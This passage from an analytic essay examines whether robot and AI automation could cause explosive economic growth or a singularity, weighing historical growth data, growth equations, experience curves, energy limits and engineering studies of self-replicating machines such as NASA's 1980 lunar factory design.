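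Roodman fitted a similar equation to world output, adding random shocks, such as epidemics, whose effects carry into later growth. In his preferred version, which uses 36 estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles. Most of the observations lie close to the middle of the range the equation predicts for them.

If the same equation continues to hold, the median estimate is that output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman doesn't expect this, since it would break the laws of physics. He takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could either speed up greatly or collapse. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources, and output accelerates and then falls to zero.

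His theoretical argument bears more directly on robots. Standard growth models produce steady growth only by assuming that some input, usually labour or technology, grows at a fixed rate regardless of output. If output can expand every input, including technology, steady growth almost never occurs. Robots would make labour an input that output can expand.

### How reliable the ancient figures are

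Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE. Kremer and Roodman both take their population figures for the years before 1900 mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman assumes an income of $400 a year per person in 10,000 BCE, and fills many of the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows average income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made survivors in Europe richer.

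He takes the margin of error to be 25% in 1700, 75% in the year 1 and 100% in 10,000 BCE. Raising or lowering all the figures in line with these margins moves his median date only to 2043 or 2050, so the result doesn't depend much on the general level of the ancient figures. The test is a weaker check on how growth varied between those dates, because it moves all the figures in the same direction.

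Garfinkel disputes that variation in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but finds almost no evidence that it had been speeding up for thousands of years before, as Kremer's theory requires. He thinks a single transition fits the evidence at least as well, and he calls most of the premodern data "extremely unreliable".

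In the comments on that post, Garfinkel describes fitting an equation like Kremer's to population before 1700 only. The exponent that links growth to population size came out between −0.2 and 0.5. The premodern figures are therefore consistent with a farming era of steady exponential growth, which an exponent of zero implies, but also with substantial acceleration, since the top of the range is close to the 0.55 that Roodman found for output.

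Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who favours the smooth view, replied that growth must once have been slower. Suppose population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before the year 1, and Hanson's figure of 4 million people at the beginning of farming would have become over 50 billion by Roman times. However, Christiano concedes that the calculation depends on the population estimate for the year 1. If population only doubled between then and 1500, steady growth implies a hundredfold rise in the earlier period, to about 400 million people, which is much more plausible. The case for smooth acceleration therefore depends heavily on an estimate that could be wrong by 75%.

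Roodman agreed in the same discussion that growth may be better described as a series of jumps. When he fitted his equation only to data up to 1700, it gave about a one-in-ten chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820. He added that jumps don't rule out another acceleration, since Hanson bases his forecast on them. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this could be the most important century in history, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with accelerating growth.

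Christiano's conclusion from the historical record is "maybe, maybe not", which is about as much as the record supports on either view. The record is a reason not to dismiss rapid growth just because it would be unusual, but it doesn't justify expecting such growth by a particular date.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

The most recent data, which are also the best, fit the smooth curve badly. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-term trend. In Roodman's results, observations from 1960 onwards fall further and further below what the equation predicts. For world output to reach infinity in 2047 on a curve with his exponent and no random shocks, it would have had to grow by about 6.5% in 2019. It grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over that period.

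Productivity may be growing by roughly equal amounts each year rather than exponentially, as Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon find in *Is Growth Additive?* (2026). If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. In an earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (2023), Philippon finds that the yearly gains became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so they seem to have increased in a few jumps rather than smoothly. But robots could make output grow quickly by adding machines and labour, even if productivity rose no faster than before.

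Supporters of the smooth curve say growth stopped accelerating because people began having fewer children. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this argument in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, which draws on a conversation with Christiano. For most of history, more output meant more food, more people and more inventors. In the twentieth century, families had fewer children than they could afford, a change called the demographic transition. Extra output no longer produced extra inventors, so growth levelled off. Tractors replaced some of the missing labour but couldn't invent things. If AI systems could do research, people could once again use extra output to increase the number of inventors.

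One of Alexander's readers objected that the graph behind this story arbitrarily measures time in years before 2020. On the graph's logarithmic scale, this spreads out the most recent points and makes the break around 1960 look sharper. Measured back from 2050 or 2100, the same points lie closer to the old line. Alexander responded by pointing to a graph of growth against the size of the economy, which doesn't depend on a reference date and shows the same pattern.

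A bigger problem for the theory is that growth in income per person hasn't closely followed population growth. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person grew by a fairly steady 1.7% a year from 1820. Alexander suggests that a growing share of people became researchers while new ideas became harder to find. Both are plausible, but they push growth in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so the theory is compatible with almost any growth rate.

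Even if the explanation is right, robots that do only physical work would restore only part of the loop, because they would add workers but not new ideas.

### Coal in place of land

Britain's Industrial Revolution shows what can happen when an economy stops depending on an input it can't make more of. Before then, that input was land, which provided food, fodder for draught animals and wood for fuel. When the population grew, more people had to live off the same land, and wages fell.

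Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025, Quarterly Journal of Economics) fitted a growth model to several centuries of British data. Until 1600, wages rose only when the population fell, which suggests that productivity wasn't growing. From 1600 to 1800, productivity grew considerably. Growth then accelerated, and wages rose more in 60 years than in the previous 200.

The evidence about land comes largely from rents. Britain's population grew by about 45% between 1750 and 1800, and its capital stock also grew quickly. If production had needed as much land as before, landowners could have charged far higher rents, but rents stayed almost flat. Wages did not fall either, although a population rise of that size would have cut them by more than a quarter in medieval times. In the model, this declining need for land explains much of the acceleration, and faster productivity growth explains less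 of it.

Coal is the most likely substitute, since a mine takes up much less land than a forest that yields the same heat. Fernihough and O'Rourke (2020) found that being near a coalfield explains much of the growth of European cities, but only after 1750. Coal can't have started the process, though, because productivity had been rising since 1600. Garfinkel cites the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which expanding trade first made British wages unusually high. With expensive workers and cheap coal, Britain was where it was profitable to develop coal-burning machines that saved labour.

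Labour today resembles land in Britain before the switch to coal, since production needs it and firms can't manufacture it. The British case supports the idea that replacing such an input can speed up growth even without much faster technical progress. But coal replaced land mainly as a source of heat and power, whereas robots would have to take over nearly all of the far wider range of work that people do.

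The British case also does not support a doubling time of one year. World output in the industrial era has doubled about every 15 years at best, because once land mattered less, the supply of workers became the main limit. If robots removed that limit, growth could run into another in the same way.

There is also no sign yet of a shift as large as Britain's from land to coal. If machines were replacing workers in the same way, labour's share of income should be falling steadily while output grows faster, but that share has not fallen much in the 2020s.

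### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus used capital's share of income as one test of whether an economic singularity was approaching. He sees the key question as how easily computers and other information technology can replace other inputs. Hanson's post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which the workforce stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, capital takes a growing share of income and growth accelerates, even though the pace of innovation stays constant.

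Nordhaus tested six predictions of his model against economic data. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about his paper, summarises the tests. One prediction is that productivity growth should accelerate, but it has been slowing. Another is that capital's share of income should approach 100%, but wages take about two thirds. By Hanson's count, the measured trend is the opposite of what the model predicts in four of the six tests. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near, which in the forum post's interpretation means not before 2100.

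The tests are good evidence that information technology had not set off an acceleration by the time Nordhaus published the final version in 2021. They are much weaker evidence about the rest of the century, because a small, fast-growing industry barely affects national totals. Christiano gives the example of an automated sector that doubles every one to two years. When it reaches a tenth of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and one or two years later it adds 10. But a sector that doubles every two years makes up only about 0.6% of the economy eight years before it reaches a tenth. At that size it adds roughly a quarter of a point to growth, too little to distinguish from an ordinary good year.

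## When accelerating growth becomes a singularity

An automated sector that doubles every two years grows exponentially, because each doubling takes as long as the last. Many forecasts of an industrial explosion also assume that the doubling time would shrink as machines became cheaper to build. A robot stock that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's example of computers that design faster computers, the stock grows about a thousandfold in just under two years and, on paper, becomes infinite after exactly two.

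### Three growth regimes

Economists often describe both kinds of growth with one equation,

dA/dt = k × A^r,

where A is the growing quantity, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows at a given moment, and k is a constant. The exponent r measures how strongly growth feeds back into further growth.

- If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. At r = 0.5, it takes 41% longer.
- If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes 0.693/k.
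- If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A reaches infinity at a definite date. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, A becomes infinite after about 3.4 years.

Roodman's estimate for the history of world output corresponds to an r of about 1.55.

In this equation, anything faster than exponential growth leads to a singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that other equations allow faster-than-exponential growth without one. In his main counterexample, the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A, so each doubling of A adds the same amount to the growth rate. If A doubles at a rate of once a year, then twice a year, then three times a year, and so on, the doublings take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year, and so on. A eventually overtakes every exponential,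 but the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue, so A is still finite at every date. Ten doublings take 2.9 years, a hundred take 5.2 and a thousand take 7.5.

A rising growth rate is not enough to show that a singularity is coming. Ord gives the example of something that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the quantity would grow faster and faster forever without ever reaching infinity.

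### How long each round takes

The equation also assumes that growth is continuous, whereas a half-built factory produces nothing. Ord therefore models growth as a series of rounds, and calls the length of each round its generation time. He proves that a singularity then requires generation times to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite, so that infinitely many rounds fit in before a definite date. It also requires the gains from those rounds to add up without limit.

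The first condition holds if generation times halve each round, but not if they shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives an example that fails the second condition, an AI system whose intelligence never more than doubles because each generation improves by half as much as the one before.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. If every round takes at least some minimum time, even a second, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so no singularity can occur however much each round adds. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. He concludes that accelerating growth without a singularity is the normal case, although it looked like a curiosity in the continuous equations.

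Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If factories take two years to build and each round quadruples their number, the generation time is two years and the doubling time is one year. If a later round also takes two years but multiplies the number by 16, the doubling time falls to six months while the generation time stays the same. If the generation time stays fixed, doubling times can therefore shrink towards zero without any possibility of a singularity.

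Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth is linear if each round adds a fixed amount and exponential if each adds a fixed percentage. If the percentage keeps rising, the growth rate still rises too. Ord finds a fixed percentage quite plausible for AI. He sketches an explosion that begins at the exponential pace of human research, accelerates while machines shorten the rounds, continues at a faster exponential pace, and then levels off.

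Ord's paper is about AI research, and the only hardware he discusses is computer chips. He describes older models in which AI systems design ever faster chips, and notes that there is a limit to how quickly manufacturers can bring out a new generation. He writes that finding a successor to the most advanced chip-printing process takes decades. Applying his result to robots and factories is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the proof holds for any feedback loop that runs in rounds, and minimum times are easier to see in construction than in software. For example, concrete takes time to set and parts take time to ship, whether people or robots do the work.

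### Experience curves

In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot growth rate to stay constant unless robots become easier to make. They estimate how quickly that would happen using experience curves, which show how far unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. If robots cost half as much, the same output pays for twice as many, and the growth rate roughly doubles.

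They found no trustworthy data for robots, so they collected figures for other sectors, mostly from papers by Nagy and colleagues (2013) and Bloom and colleagues (2020). The last column of the table converts these figures into the fall in cost per doubling.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
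| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Moore's law (computer chips) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 | 50% |

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings, the growth rate rises by 26% each time the number of robots doubles, and r is 1.33. This feedback is weaker than Roodman found in the history of world output.

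The table only weakly supports this range. ARK Invest published no raw data for the only row about robots. The rows for agriculture, chips and the whole economy count doublings of cumulative research spending instead of units produced, as Davidson and Hadshar explain in a footnote. They assume that research on robots would double whenever the robot stock does, which is reasonable but untested.

A more serious problem is that experience curves don't show whether production caused the fall in cost. Suppose an industry's output doubles every ten years while general progress in science and computing cuts its costs by 2.3% a year. Costs then halve in 30 years, or three doublings, which matches the row for the whole economy. If output instead doubled every year and general progress continued at its old pace, halving the cost would take 30 doublings. The real figure is probably in between, because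 firms do learn by producing, but nobody has watched a large industry double every year for long enough to find out.

Robots also need factories, power stations and mines, whose costs may fall more slowly. Suppose robots make up half the cost of expanding the economy and buildings the other half. The cost of robots halves with every doubling, while the cost of buildings takes ten doublings to halve. After ten doublings robots are a thousand times cheaper, but the total cost has fallen only to a quarter, so the growth rate has risen fourfold instead of a thousandfold. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that equipment whose costs fall more slowly could hold growth back.

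Finally, a machine that costs half as much doesn't necessarily take half as long to build. So while an experience curve is direct evidence about how many machines each round can add, it is only indirect evidence about how short a round can become.

However, every figure in the table comes from industries run by people. AI engineers might learn more from each doubling, for instance by pooling data from millions of robots, and costs would then fall faster than in the table.

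### A doubling time that shrinks

Davidson and Hadshar estimate from national accounts and robot prices that a fully automated economy would start with a doubling time of about a year. If the doubling time then halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. The total time approaches six years, so the model reaches infinity after six years. If the doubling time halved after every doubling, the model would reach infinity after two years, and if it halved after every five doublings, it would take ten years.

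A minimum generation time prevents a singularity. Suppose each generation of machines doubles the stock, so generation time equals doubling time. The table shows how many years growth takes for different minimum generation times.

| Doublings | Growth in stock | Constant one-year doubling | Shrinking, no minimum | Shrinking, one-month minimum | Shrinking, six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
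| 3 | 8-fold | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 256-fold | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 1 million-fold | 20 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 11.5 |
| 30 | 1 billion-fold | 30 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 16.5 |
| Unlimited | infinite | never | 6 | never | never |

If doubling times can't fall below some minimum, growth becomes exponential once they reach it. A six-month minimum takes effect after only three years, and the stock then doubles every six months.

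This assumes that each generation only doubles the stock. If machines keep getting cheaper while the rounds stay the same length, each round can add more than the last. Suppose every round takes a year and the stock doubles in the first. The number of new machines per existing machine then doubles each time the stock grows eightfold. The stock multiplies by 2 in the first year, 2.3 in the second, 2.7 in the third and 6.6 in the sixth. After six years, when the model without a minimum reaches infinity, the stock has grown about 1,100-fold. Its growth keeps accelerating, but the stock is finite at every date, as Ord's result implies.

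### Could robots double in less than a day?

Davidson and Hadshar suggest that if experience curves continued, the doubling time would fall below a day before the Earth could support no more robots. They assume that robots could use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and that each would need 100 watts, about as much as a human body. That would power 10^14 robots. Companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by 2025, so reaching that number would take a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. The doubling time would then be a few hours by their middle estimate and a few days by their most cautious one.

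The result depends heavily on how many doublings there is room for. If all the world's energy use has to grow along with the robots, 5% of the sunlight at the Earth's surface allows only about 8 doublings. If only the robots' energy use has to grow, and they start at 5 million using a kilowatt each, it allows about 20. The table shows the doubling time at each of these ceilings, assuming it starts at one year and ignoring any minimum generation time.

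| Doublings of the stock that halve the doubling time | After 8 doublings | After 20 doublings | After 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 days | 30 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 | 8 weeks | 4 days | 9 hours |
| 5 | 4 months | 3 weeks | 6 days |

If the stock has room for only 8 doublings, the doubling time stays above a day even on the fastest curve. With room for 20, the doubling time falls below a day only if it halves at least once for about every 2.3 doublings of the stock. If it halves once every three doublings, getting below a day would take about 26 doublings. On the fastest curve, 20 doublings would cut the doubling time to 30 seconds, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone can extrapolate an experience curve that far.

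The lower ceiling fits the claim better because the one-year starting estimate is for physical capital in general, including the factories and machines that make robots, and all of it would have to keep doubling. Robots alone could grow faster than the rest of the economy for a while, because 5 million of them at a kilowatt each use only about 0.025% of the world's energy. But after about 12 doublings, they would use as much as the whole world does now. Each halving of the energy machines need would raise either ceiling by only one doubling.

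Davidson and Hadshar also support doubling times of days or weeks with examples from biology, which don't depend on experience curves. The curves alone don't justify the claim that doubling times would fall below a day. If the lower ceiling is right, acceleration doesn't matter much. When the doubling time halves every three doublings, the economy reaches the ceiling after five years instead of eight.

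### Data as a by-product of production

Robots could also improve because they produce data as they work, and AI systems learn from it. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, June 2026) builds a growth model around this loop. In the model, production consists of many tasks, and firms use either people or machines for each, whichever is cheaper. Every unit of a task that the economy produces adds data about that task, and more data makes machines better at it, with diminishing returns.

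If the amount of capital is fixed, automation in this model is slow. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time, so if it halves between the first year and the tenth, it doesn't halve again until about the hundredth. If people can invest in more machines, output becomes infinite at a finite date. More output generates more data, which raises the yearly output of each machine (the a in the growth formula g = s·a − d), so the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. This means that r in the first equation is above 1. Diminishing returns to data bring r closer to 1, but it always stays above 1.

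The proof doesn't establish when this would happen, and it could take a very long time. Suppose the growth rate rises with the tenth root of output, so that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by only 7%. An economy that starts at 3% a year then reaches infinite output after about 330 years. One whose first doubling takes a year reaches it after about 15 years.

The explosion depends on assuming that data is a free by-product of production and never goes out of date, that machines with enough data can do any task, and that their productivity at each task has no upper limit. It also requires that nothing in production is in fixed supply except labour, which machines replace. In the version with investment, Farboodi and colleagues also assume that all tasks are alike and that data from one task is useless for another. They say this simplification doesn't affect the main result. Unlike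 Nordhaus, they don't have to assume that machines can easily replace labour in the economy as a whole, because machines eventually take over every task.

The least plausible assumption for robots is that their productivity can grow without limit. It comes from language models, whose prediction errors fall steadily as training data grows. Farboodi and colleagues take productivity to be one divided by the error, possibly raised to some power, and call this a "substantial" assumption. If a robot that botches one weld in ten learns to botch none, it produces only 11% more good welds, although one divided by its error rate has gone to infinity. Ord makes a similar point about AI systems, whose average time between failures can become infinite when their success rate has only risen to 100%. Farboodi and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the cost of machine work would fall towards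 zero anyway as capital accumulates. That may be a good reason to expect machines to take over every task, but not to expect infinite output. If robot productivity levelled off, growth would settle at an exponential rate.

The model also runs in continuous time, so robots can use new data the moment it exists. Ord's result suggests that even a one-day delay to collect the data, retrain the robots and send them back to work would remove the singularity, although growth might still accelerate for a long time.

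### Whether acceleration can last

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has given good evidence for acceleration on this scale. He disputes the idea that AI systems will improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people. He sets aside weaker economic claims, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously, so his objections apply to robots only by analogy.

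Thorstad's central point is that a singularity requires growth to stay fast through many orders of magnitude, and that a period of fast growth is poor evidence that it will. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The same objection applies to experience curves, which engineers measured over a limited range and Davidson and Hadshar extend over 30 doublings. Ord agrees that measurements over a limited period can't show that a singularity is coming, but adds that they can't rule one out either.

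Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, for example, the productivity of computer chip research fell 18-fold, and the industry kept up Moore's law only by spending far more on research. This is a weaker objection to the robot argument, because experience curves already include diminishing returns. If costs halve every three doublings, each halving takes eight times as much cumulative production as the one before. Growth accelerates anyway, because by then there are eight times as many robots and each can build new ones at half the old cost.

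Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks applies more directly to robots. Better computer hardware requires people to mine materials, build plants and equipment, and supply energy. He accepts that all of this could speed up, but finds it implausible that every step would become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Cutting industry's doubling time from a year to a day would require the whole chain to run 365 times faster, and a single slow step would prevent this.

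In the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper, Jaime Sevilla of the research institute Epoch AI replied that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth (r above 1) if AI can do most useful work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers, even with strong diminishing returns to research. He added that even under weaker assumptions, growth could be up to ten times as fast as in today's richest economies. Thorstad answered that his paper was about technology, not the economy, and that people should not confuse accelerating growth with growth that has jumped to a higher rate. This is a fair answer to Sevilla's second claim, since an economy that grows by a steady 20% a year isn't accelerating, but it doesn't answer the first, because hyperbolic growth does accelerate.

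Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed in the same discussion that "singularity" should mean roughly a tenfold increase in the economy within a decade. That requires growth of 26% a year, or a doubling about every three years, and growth doesn't have to accelerate after reaching that rate. By this standard, most of Thorstad's case doesn't count against an industrial explosion. Even at a constant doubling time of one year, industry would grow 256-fold in eight years, which is about as much as the lower energy ceiling allows.

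## Engineering studies of machines that copy themselves

Models of explosive growth assume that machines can make more machines without people, which is the second premise of the robot argument. Mathematicians and engineers have studied this premise since the late 1940s and have found no law of physics or logic that rules it out. But nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw materials, and the most detailed design assumes its replication time instead of deriving it.

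### Von Neumann's machine

The mathematician John von Neumann devised a scheme in which a machine copies itself by using one description in two ways. The scheme avoids an old argument that no machine could copy itself. According to that argument, the machine would need a description of itself, and because the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a controller in von Neumann's scheme directs two other modules. These are a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies, and a copier, which duplicates a description without acting on it.

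The description covers the constructor, copier and controller, but not itself. The controller first has the constructor build a new set of all three. It then has the copier duplicate the description and gives the duplicate to the new machine, which can repeat the cycle. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) adds that the number of machines then grows without bound. Living cells likewise read DNA to make proteins and copy it when they divide.

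Von Neumann proved that a machine could copy itself in an imaginary world, a grid of squares that each have 29 possible states and react only to their four neighbours. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) also describes his less formal version, a robot surrounded by spare parts. The robot picks up a part, checks it against its instructions, throws it back if it is wrong, and joins the right ones until it has a copy of itself.

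The sea of parts removes much of the difficulty in this version. Von Neumann noted that complicated enough parts would make the problem trivial. The NASA team gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. Von Neumann's proof therefore shows that self-copying is logically possible, but it doesn't explain where the parts come from.

### Closure and the last few per cent

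Closure is the share of its own needs that a system can supply. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on the NASA study, distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. They also ask whether a factory can make every kind of part, enough of each, and all of them fast enough. Early studies of manufacturing in space put closure of matter at 90–96%. The remaining parts, which engineers call "vitamin parts", include microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

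Vitamin parts, the ones a self-copying machine can't make for itself, weigh little but are hard to make because making them requires more machines, which have parts of their own. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires an average of 0.5 new kinds. Those new kinds require others in turn, and the total comes to 2,000. If each kind requires 0.9 new ones, the total is 10,000, and if each requires one or more, the total grows without limit.

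Rare elements cause a similar problem. The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory must process to obtain every element in its own machinery. The last column of the table applies these ratios to a factory that makes 100 tonnes of machinery a year.

| Material the factory must make | Elements | Soil per kg of product | Soil per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix used by American industry | 84 | 2,984 kg | 298,000 tonnes |
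| Average mix of non-fuel minerals people use | 28 | 1,631 kg | 163,000 tonnes |
| NASA's factory design | 18 | 45 kg | 4,500 tonnes |

All three reach 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of product, so most of the digging is for the last 10%. The team estimates that a lunar factory able to supply all 84 elements would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. Replication is much faster if the machines can be designed to work without the rare elements.

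Importing the vitamin parts avoids this problem as long as the supply grows as fast as the factory. A 100-tonne factory with 95% closure needs 5 tonnes of imports to double in its first year. If it keeps doubling annually, it needs 2,560 tonnes in its tenth year. If outside suppliers can expand by only 10% a year, the factory's growth must eventually slow to 10% a year too.

The world economy already makes all its own machines, with people doing much of the work. An industrial explosion would require automating the entire chain that supplies robot factories, including the chip plants and chemical works, and nobody knows how small that chain could be. The software engineer Carl Feynman (2024) argues in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* that the whole economy is the smallest system that can reproduce itself. One of his readers objected that some of its products, such as pianos, are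 clearly unnecessary for this.

### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team in California designed a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-tonne "seed" and copy itself. Robots would pave the ground with melted rock and dig up soil. The factory would use acid to extract elements from the soil, cast and machine parts, assemble them, and extend a canopy of solar cells over the site.

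The team chose the most important numbers before it worked out the details.

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the seed | 100 tonnes | Assumed |
| Replication time | 1 year | Assumed |
| Machinery needed to make 100 tonnes a year | 63–146 tonnes | Estimated for each subsystem |
| Power needed | 0.47–11.5 megawatts | Estimated for each subsystem |
| Soil per kg of product | 45 kg | Calculated from soil samples and the planned materials |

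The team chose 100 tonnes because four Apollo missions could land roughly that much, the head of NASA had already used the figure in public, and some equipment could not be made much smaller. The smallest practical acid plant, for example, weighed about a tonne. The estimates for the subsystems are consistent with a replication time of one year, but their ranges are too wide to confirm it. The team called the numbers "only crude estimates" and the design a proof of principle.

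The design has no official list of parts that the factory could not make. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that the team wanted the factory to supply all its own materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily all its own information, since people on Earth could control the machines. The plan even included a chip plant, with a mass of 7 tonnes according to the book and 3 tonnes according to the team's summary table. But the team never listed every part in the factory, so it could not show that the factory could make them all. The chip plant is probably the least credible item, because chipmaking needs very pure chemicals and specialised tools, which the same few tonnes of equipment would have to produce.

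The team forecast that output could reach about a million tonnes a year within ten "working years". Each of these lasts two calendar years in its table, presumably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon is in darkness half the time. The forecast also assumes that all existing factories cooperate on each new one, so that capacity compounds continuously and doubles every 0.69 working years, giving 12,367 factories after ten working years. If each factory built its own copy instead, there would be only 512, making about 51,000 tonnes a year.

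### Lackner and Wendt's desert robots

In *Exponential Growth of Large Self-Reproducing Machine Systems* (1995), the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a desert colony on Earth made up of solar panels and small robots called auxons, which run along electrified ceramic tracks. Some robots scrape up dirt and carry it to furnaces that extract metal and silicon, and others turn these materials into more panels and robots. Freitas and Merkle report a doubling time of three to six months. *Robot, Build Thyself*, a magazine article by Bass based on interviews with the two physicists, gives six months.

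Lackner and Wendt worked out the chemistry in more detail than the robots. Their process separates the ten most common elements in desert soil at up to 2,300°C, using only reagents made from those same ten elements. Because the process doesn't rely on rare elements, the colony would not have to process much more soil than it used. Industry had already tried parts of the process, and one pilot plant had used carbon to make aluminium. However, Freitas and Merkle note that hydrogen, which can explode in air, could leak from the furnaces at such temperatures.

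Bass describes the system as having closure, but Freitas and Merkle found no attempt to show this in full. The paper doesn't specify what the robots, sensors, furnaces or chip plant consist of. Lackner and Wendt told Bass they were trying to show that the idea wasn't impossible, not to draw up blueprints. Without a design for the robots, nobody can check whether they could do the work in three to six months.

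The growth figures in the article also conflict. Bass writes that a colony the size of a football field could cover the continent in ten years. North America is about 5 billion times as large as a football field, so covering it takes 32 doublings, or 16 years at six months each. Finishing in ten years requires a doubling time of less than four months.

### Later plans for industry in space

Later proposals mostly keep people in control and import the hardest parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a lunar factory, proposed in 2004, that would begin with only 5 to 10 tonnes of equipment, including two robots, a small furnace, mirrors and solar panels. Operators on Earth would build the rest by remote control. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) discusses a factory with 80% closure, meaning that it would make 80% of the mass of each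 copy and the rest would be sent from Earth. A factory with full closure would be heavier because it would need more kinds of manufacturing.

The factory in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) makes simple machines and gets most of the complicated ones from Earth. On Mars or Mercury, its crew of astronauts grows along with it, so the supply of astronauts would limit its growth.

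*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) finds that a lunar system needs material from asteroids to achieve full closure. It also concludes that closure favours simple machines over sophisticated ones. This is a drawback for robots on Earth, which have to compete with products from the whole world economy.

### What people have built

Some machines can assemble copies of themselves from finished parts. Sipper recounts in *Go Forth* that around 1960 the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger made plywood blocks that showed a simple form of self-replication. In *Self-reproducing machines* (2005), Zykov and colleagues describe a robot made of cubes that copies itself by stacking more cubes. Jackrit Suthakorn and Gregory Chirikjian built a replicating robot from Lego. *Robotic Budding* (2026) continues this work with identical modules that form robots of different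 shapes. In these modular systems, the robots do the assembly, but people supply the modules, which contain most of the complexity.

Other machines make some of their own parts, but people do the assembly. The RepRap 3D printer prints its own plastic parts, but not its motors or electronics. Ellery (2016) argues in *Are self replicating machines feasible* that printing those as well would show that a printer could be a universal constructor. RepRap's *Doubling time* describes a hypothetical scenario in which each owner spends a week assembling a printer, uses it to print two more sets of parts, and posts them to two other people. Some people call this "exponential assembly" instead of self-replication, because the number of printers depends on how many people are willing to build one.

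*First attempt at self-reproducing machine tool (SRMT)* describes a similar result with metal. Between 1995 and 1997, a hobbyist built two milling machines that could make their own parts, except those he could buy as standard stock. The machines lacked full closure of parts because he bought some of them, and lacked closure of information because an operator controlled the machines.

In 1980 the Japanese company FANUC announced a factory in which robots would make other robots, supervised by a staff of 100, according to Freitas and Zachary. FANUC expected sales of $70 million in the first year, rising to $300 million with 200 staff after five years. That is less than a tenth of the staff an ordinary factory would need for the same output. The plan saved a great deal of labour inside the factory, but the factory still depended on mines, steelworks and power stations run by people.

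The same applies to a humanoid that works on a humanoid assembly line. If final assembly is a tenth of all the work that goes into a robot, automating it completely leaves nine tenths of the work to people elsewhere. A better measure of progress towards reproduction would be the human labour still needed across the whole supply chain to make each new robot.

### Why smaller machines might copy themselves faster

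A lathe one fifth the normal size makes cuts that are one fifth as long. If its cutting tool moves at the usual speed, each cut takes a fifth of the time. The small lathe removes 1/25 as much metal per second, but it weighs 1/125 as much, so it removes its own weight in metal five times as quickly. Freitas and Merkle trace the idea of shrinking workshops to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, who proposed a hierarchy of machine shops that would build ever smaller ones.

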